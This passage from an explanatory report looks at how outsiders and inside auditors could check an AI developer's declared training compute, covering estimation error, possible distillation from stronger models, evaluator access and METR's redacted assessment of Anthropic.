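
If one of those models really used 10²⁶ FLOP, the original guess was three times the true figure. With efficiency improving sixfold a year, that error equals about seven months of progress. An outsider who trusted the guess could have accused Anthropic of hiding two thirds of its compute, even though its count was accurate.

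McCandlish's explanation is that Anthropic probably trains models more efficiently than its competitors, though Anthropic can't see their data. A developer that had understated its compute would give the same explanation. But Anthropic had little to gain from a false claim, because it has recommended since June that regulators lower the compute threshold for large developers from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cover more of its own models. It argues that the higher threshold can miss capable models.

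An upper limit on compute that applies to "most" models is also of little use for judging a particular step. Nesov points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and speculates that one of the smaller Opus models learned from Mythos. If so, a low compute count for the smaller model might be due to learning from Mythos as well as to efficient training.

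### What auditors inside a company can see

An auditor inside the company could settle many of these questions. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as compute allocation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists evaluators with "employee-like access" among the five principles Amodei proposes for legislation.

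| Question | What an outsider has | What an inside auditor could examine |
|---|---|---|
| How much compute did the company use? | Estimates from spending and chips | Job logs and a list of the company's chips |
| Did the model have a teacher? | Announcements | The source of its training data |
| Are the training methods unusually efficient? | A comparison with other companies | Experiments with the old and new methods |
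| Is there a stronger version? | Released models | Unreleased models and variants |

The experiments matter most when a model seems too capable for its declared compute. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and thinks they should publish the data. If a developer says that better methods saved it three quarters of the compute, it should have results from before the training run that show roughly a fourfold gain. A developer that had instead left compute out of the count would have to invent those results. An auditor could ask for them and repeat one or two of the experiments.

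Even with inside access, reviewers may not get clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used a lot of confidential evidence to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained significantly uncertain. GPU-hours are easier to interpret than research productivity, but deciding which jobs count as capabilities work would require similar judgment.

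The public may also see little of what an auditor finds. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. METR had negotiated the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

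An auditor who checks scaling steps would need at least the same rights. The details that explain an unusually low compute count, such as a better training method, are the ones a company most wants to keep from competitors. A regulator could ask to see the full evidence in confidence, so that enforcement wouldn't depend on a redacted public report.
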